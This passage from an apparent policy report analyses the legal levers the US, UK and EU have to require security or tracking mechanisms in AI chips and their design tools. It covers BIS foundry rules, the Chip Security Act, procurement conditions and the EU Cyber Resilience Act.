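Synopsys and Cadence are Californian companies, so the US government can regulate their exports and, with a suitable statute, their domestic business. Siemens EDA, formerly Mentor Graphics, has a German parent but is based mainly in Oregon. US export rules still apply to American software when a foreign company owns it or resells it from abroad, which is why BIS could also restrict Siemens in 2025.

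Germany could also license Siemens's exports under the EU's dual-use regulation, which covers goods and software with both civilian and military uses. Those powers apply mainly to sales outside the EU, so they wouldn't let the government decide what goes into a chip that a German company designed for German customers.

Arm is the hardest case because it is based in Cambridge, England, and the UK government controls exports of its technology. US rules apply to Arm's designs only if they are of American origin, contain enough controlled American technology or fall under a special rule for foreign products. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, Arm suspended its dealings with the company because Arm's designs contained American technology. After a review, Arm concluded that its main architectures were of UK origin and that it could still supply them to Huawei.

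A US licence condition might therefore cover a processor core that Arm designed in Texas but not the architecture licence that goes with it. To cover everything Arm licenses, the US government would probably need the UK's help. The UK could pass a law binding Arm, but ministers would have to accept the risk that Arm's customers would move to RISC-V.

### Foundries as the checkpoint

BIS already makes one group of suppliers screen chip designers, but it chose foundries and packagers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry has to presume that a logic chip made on an advanced process is a controlled AI chip. It can overcome that presumption in three ways:

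1. BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets the criteria to count as "authorised".
2. The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that it has few enough transistors.
3. A packager on BIS's approved list confirms the transistor count.

Authorised designers must be headquartered in Taiwan or a listed partner country, and must not have a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. They also give information to the foundry, which has to pass it to BIS. From April 2026, a designer had to apply for full approval, and its authorised status would lapse 180 days after it applied.

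BIS relied on transistor counts because it preferred facts that a foundry or packager could verify. It had found that customers could misstate a chip's performance, that contracts might stop a foundry from analysing the design file, and that performance was hard to judge from the file anyway. This matters for the vendor route because checking whether a security block actually controls a chip would require much more design analysis than BIS was willing to rely on when it chose transistor counts.

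In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the system in the same rule that restricted remote access to AI chips, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in South Korea's Electronic Times. Small designers without BIS approval had mostly used the second and third routes, under a usual limit of 30 billion transistors. Those routes are now closed to designers that are based, or have their ultimate parent, in China, Russia or another country of concern, and to designers from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up fronts in South-East Asia and splitting an AI chip into pieces that each stay under the limit.

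BIS's summary of the rule does not mention EDA vendors. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises data-centre operators, cloud providers, chip designers, foundries and packagers to review their compliance, but does not list EDA vendors. The rule does restrict who may receive software and technology associated with controlled chips, but it does not require anyone to add a circuit.

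A government could adapt this system to require a security block by making the block a condition of becoming an approved designer. BIS or a laboratory would examine the design, and the foundry would only need to check a list. Designers would have a strong reason to comply, because they would lose access to the foundry if they refused, whatever software they had used.

Export law might also reach some chips meant for American customers. Foundries in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, and US rules can cover a handover from a foundry to a packager there. The January 2025 rule included a worldwide licence requirement that applied to shipments to or within any destination. The November rule ended that requirement, but Morrison Foerster notes that it kept the worldwide scope of the provision that brings foreign-made advanced chips under US jurisdiction. BIS could probably use that scope again,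 although applying export law to an American company's chips on their way to an American data centre would invite a legal challenge. Export law would still not cover chips made, packaged and used in the United States.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act is a bill to detect smuggled AI chips. Representative Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered its June 2026 text as an addition to the House's annual defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

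The Commerce Department would study possible mechanisms and report to Congress within 210 days of the bill becoming law. It would propose regulations within 270 days and finish them within a year. From then on, every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to verify whether the chip had been illegally diverted.

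Despite the name, that mechanism need not be on the chip. The amendment allows:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from a trusted company, normally an American one, that it can account for all its chips
- location checks in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server, using software or firmware
- other methods that Commerce considers reliable enough

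The company statements that the amendment calls "attestations" are made by people and carry no signature from the chip. An exporter whose customers accepted inspections might not have to change its product. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so a smuggler who knew the schedule could move chips before the inspectors came.

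The requirement is also weaker than in the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. Rehman quotes the March text as applying the duty "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version applies it "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in Commerce's own report. Both versions refer to techniques that are already feasible when the bill becomes law, which favours firmware and inspections over new circuits.

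Under its own terms, the bill does not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches, geofencing or anything else that may hinder a chip's function, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The duty does not cover foundries unless they also design the chip, and it does not cover any chips in the United States. Representative Bill Foster's original plan, as Reuters described it, would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up.

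These clauses limit what the bill directs, but they do not ban hardware mechanisms, and another clause preserves Commerce's existing powers. Commerce might therefore still ask for a hardware mechanism under export law, though it could not cite this bill as an instruction to do so.

The bill does allow for stronger mechanisms later. Within two years of enactment, and then annually for three more years, Commerce would assess possible improvements, including protection against tampering. It would have to estimate their cost, their effect on performance, any new weaknesses they would introduce, and what an attacker would have to spend to defeat them at scale. It could then require an improvement within two years of the assessment. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the first such requirement might come as late as the end of 2030 and the last at the end of 2033. New chips would take longer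 to reach most data centres.

### What the bill leaves for the vendors

The bill covers AI chips for data centres and the computers that contain them, but not EDA software or IP blocks. It also excludes CPUs, so Arm's AGI CPU would be exempt. Synopsys could supply a design for an AI chip's memory controller without taking on any duty to secure the finished chip.

One power that could apply to the vendors would let Commerce demand information for a record of where exported chips are and who uses them. It could demand this from "any person involved in the design" of such a chip, as well as from manufacturers, sellers and distributors. A licensor that had supplied the chip's root of trust would probably be covered, and might have to explain how that component worked. The argument is weaker for a company that only supplied the layout software, and such a company would usually have little information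 to give. In either case, Commerce could demand only information needed for the record, and could not use this power to make Cadence change its software.

Under the bill's later assessments, Commerce would encourage and support work it thought necessary on tracing materials and data through a product's life, and on sharing information about security mechanisms without revealing trade secrets. Vendors could contribute signed records from their design tools, but the bill would not compel them to produce these records.

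Another House amendment shows that lawmakers tend to see this software as something to keep from rivals. The text from the House Rules Committee (2026) lists the software needed to design advanced chips among the advantages that the United States and its allies hold, and calls for continued updates to export controls. It gives no support to using the software to change what customers design.

### The feasibility dispute and the bill's progress

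The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives reacted in private talks with "yeah, of course we can do this".

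Foster has a bill to promote, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But he has designed chips, and Nvidia has confirmed that its Fleet Intelligence tool could indicate which country a GPU is in, though it would not say whether this could prevent smuggling. The objection is also weaker against the June text, which calls only for feasible techniques and accepts audits instead of tracking. Foster and the association were arguing about location checks, so none of this settles whether a new hardware block would work.

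The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that the Senate's defence bill would include the bill and two other chip bills in a package of amendments agreed by senior senators. Senate Democrats had just voted against starting debate on the defence bill, for unrelated reasons. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's was still the committee version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

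On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the chip measures for the first time. The Chip Security Act was therefore still under negotiation in early December. The final version could differ from the June text, but there is no sign that Congress is considering a duty on EDA vendors.

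### A statute for domestic sales

Congress would need to pass a broader law to cover chips that American companies design and use at home. The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers', and the Commerce Department uses it to survey industries. Neither power looks like a sound basis for requiring a private company to put particular circuits in a chip for a private buyer.

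American telephone law offers a possible model. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 places the main duty on phone companies, which must be able to carry out lawful wiretaps. Their equipment suppliers must provide the necessary features within a reasonable time and at a reasonable price. The Act does not let law enforcement agencies demand a specific design.

A chip statute could follow the same pattern. It would require chip designers such as Nvidia and Google to include a block that met a published standard, IP licensors to offer a compliant block on fair terms, and EDA vendors to support it in their tools. This would use the vendors' skills without making them responsible for what a customer did later. The statute could also override existing IP licences, which Arm could not do in its dispute with Qualcomm. It would need a definition of an AI chip that designers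 could not easily avoid, and someone to inspect the resulting chips.

### Government purchasing

A government can also ask for a security block in the equipment it buys. In 2007, the US Defense Department told its agencies to buy computers with a trusted platform module, a small root-of-trust chip. Computer makers that wanted the department's business could add the part, so the department didn't have to regulate Intel or any design software company.

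A proposed US rule shows how such conditions spread through a supply chain. From 23 December 2027, it would stop federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from certain Chinese companies, including SMIC (Wiley, *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*). It would also cover electronic services. Sellers would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into what their products contain and certify the result (Inside Government Contracts, *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition*, 2026). The proposal also includes a disclosure duty for sales to non-federal customers (Mayer Brown, *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Prohibit Acquisition of Semiconductors from China*, 2026), which could affect the wider market.

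Congress ordered that ban in a 2022 defence law. The executive could probably require a root of trust in its own AI servers without a new statute, as the Defense Department did for computers. Each supplier would then ask its own supplier for proof, until the request reached the chip designer and perhaps an IP licensor. An EDA vendor would receive such a request only if the government wanted evidence from the design process.

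Federal purchasing rules would have limited effect because the large AI companies buy far more accelerators than the US government does. Nvidia could make a special version for federal customers and leave the block out of the rest. A condition on the cloud services the government buys would have more effect, especially if a provider found it cheaper to use one kind of chip everywhere. Purchasing rules are also better suited to blocks that protect the buyer, because an agency would not want its own computers to depend on a licence that someone else could withhold.

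### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever the seller is based. Duties to report exploited weaknesses and serious incidents began in September 2026, and most other duties apply from December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

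The main duty falls on the product's manufacturer. A company that sells an AI accelerator in Europe would have to protect it against unauthorised access, guard the integrity of its software and provide security updates. The company would also have to take care that components from other companies did not weaken the accelerator's security. The Act classes processors and custom chips with security functions as "important" products, which face stricter assessment. A root of trust would help a designer meet these obligations, though the Act does not require one.

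The Act covers the vendors as sellers of their own products. Synopsys has to secure the design software it sells in Europe, but this does not make it responsible for every chip designed with that software. A licensed IP block may also count as a component sold separately, in which case Arm or Cadence would have duties for that block. The Act is less clear about blocks delivered as RTL than about finished chips.

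The present Act would be difficult to use to require a block that reports to a regulator or turns a chip off, because its requirements protect users, such as by limiting the data a product processes and keeping its essential functions available. The European Commission can add new categories to the list of important products, but new essential requirements would need legislation. The Act would also probably not cover an accelerator that a cloud company designed and used only in its own data centres, since the company would not be placing it on the market. The UK's equivalent law is narrower still, because it covers consumer devices and not data-centre chips.
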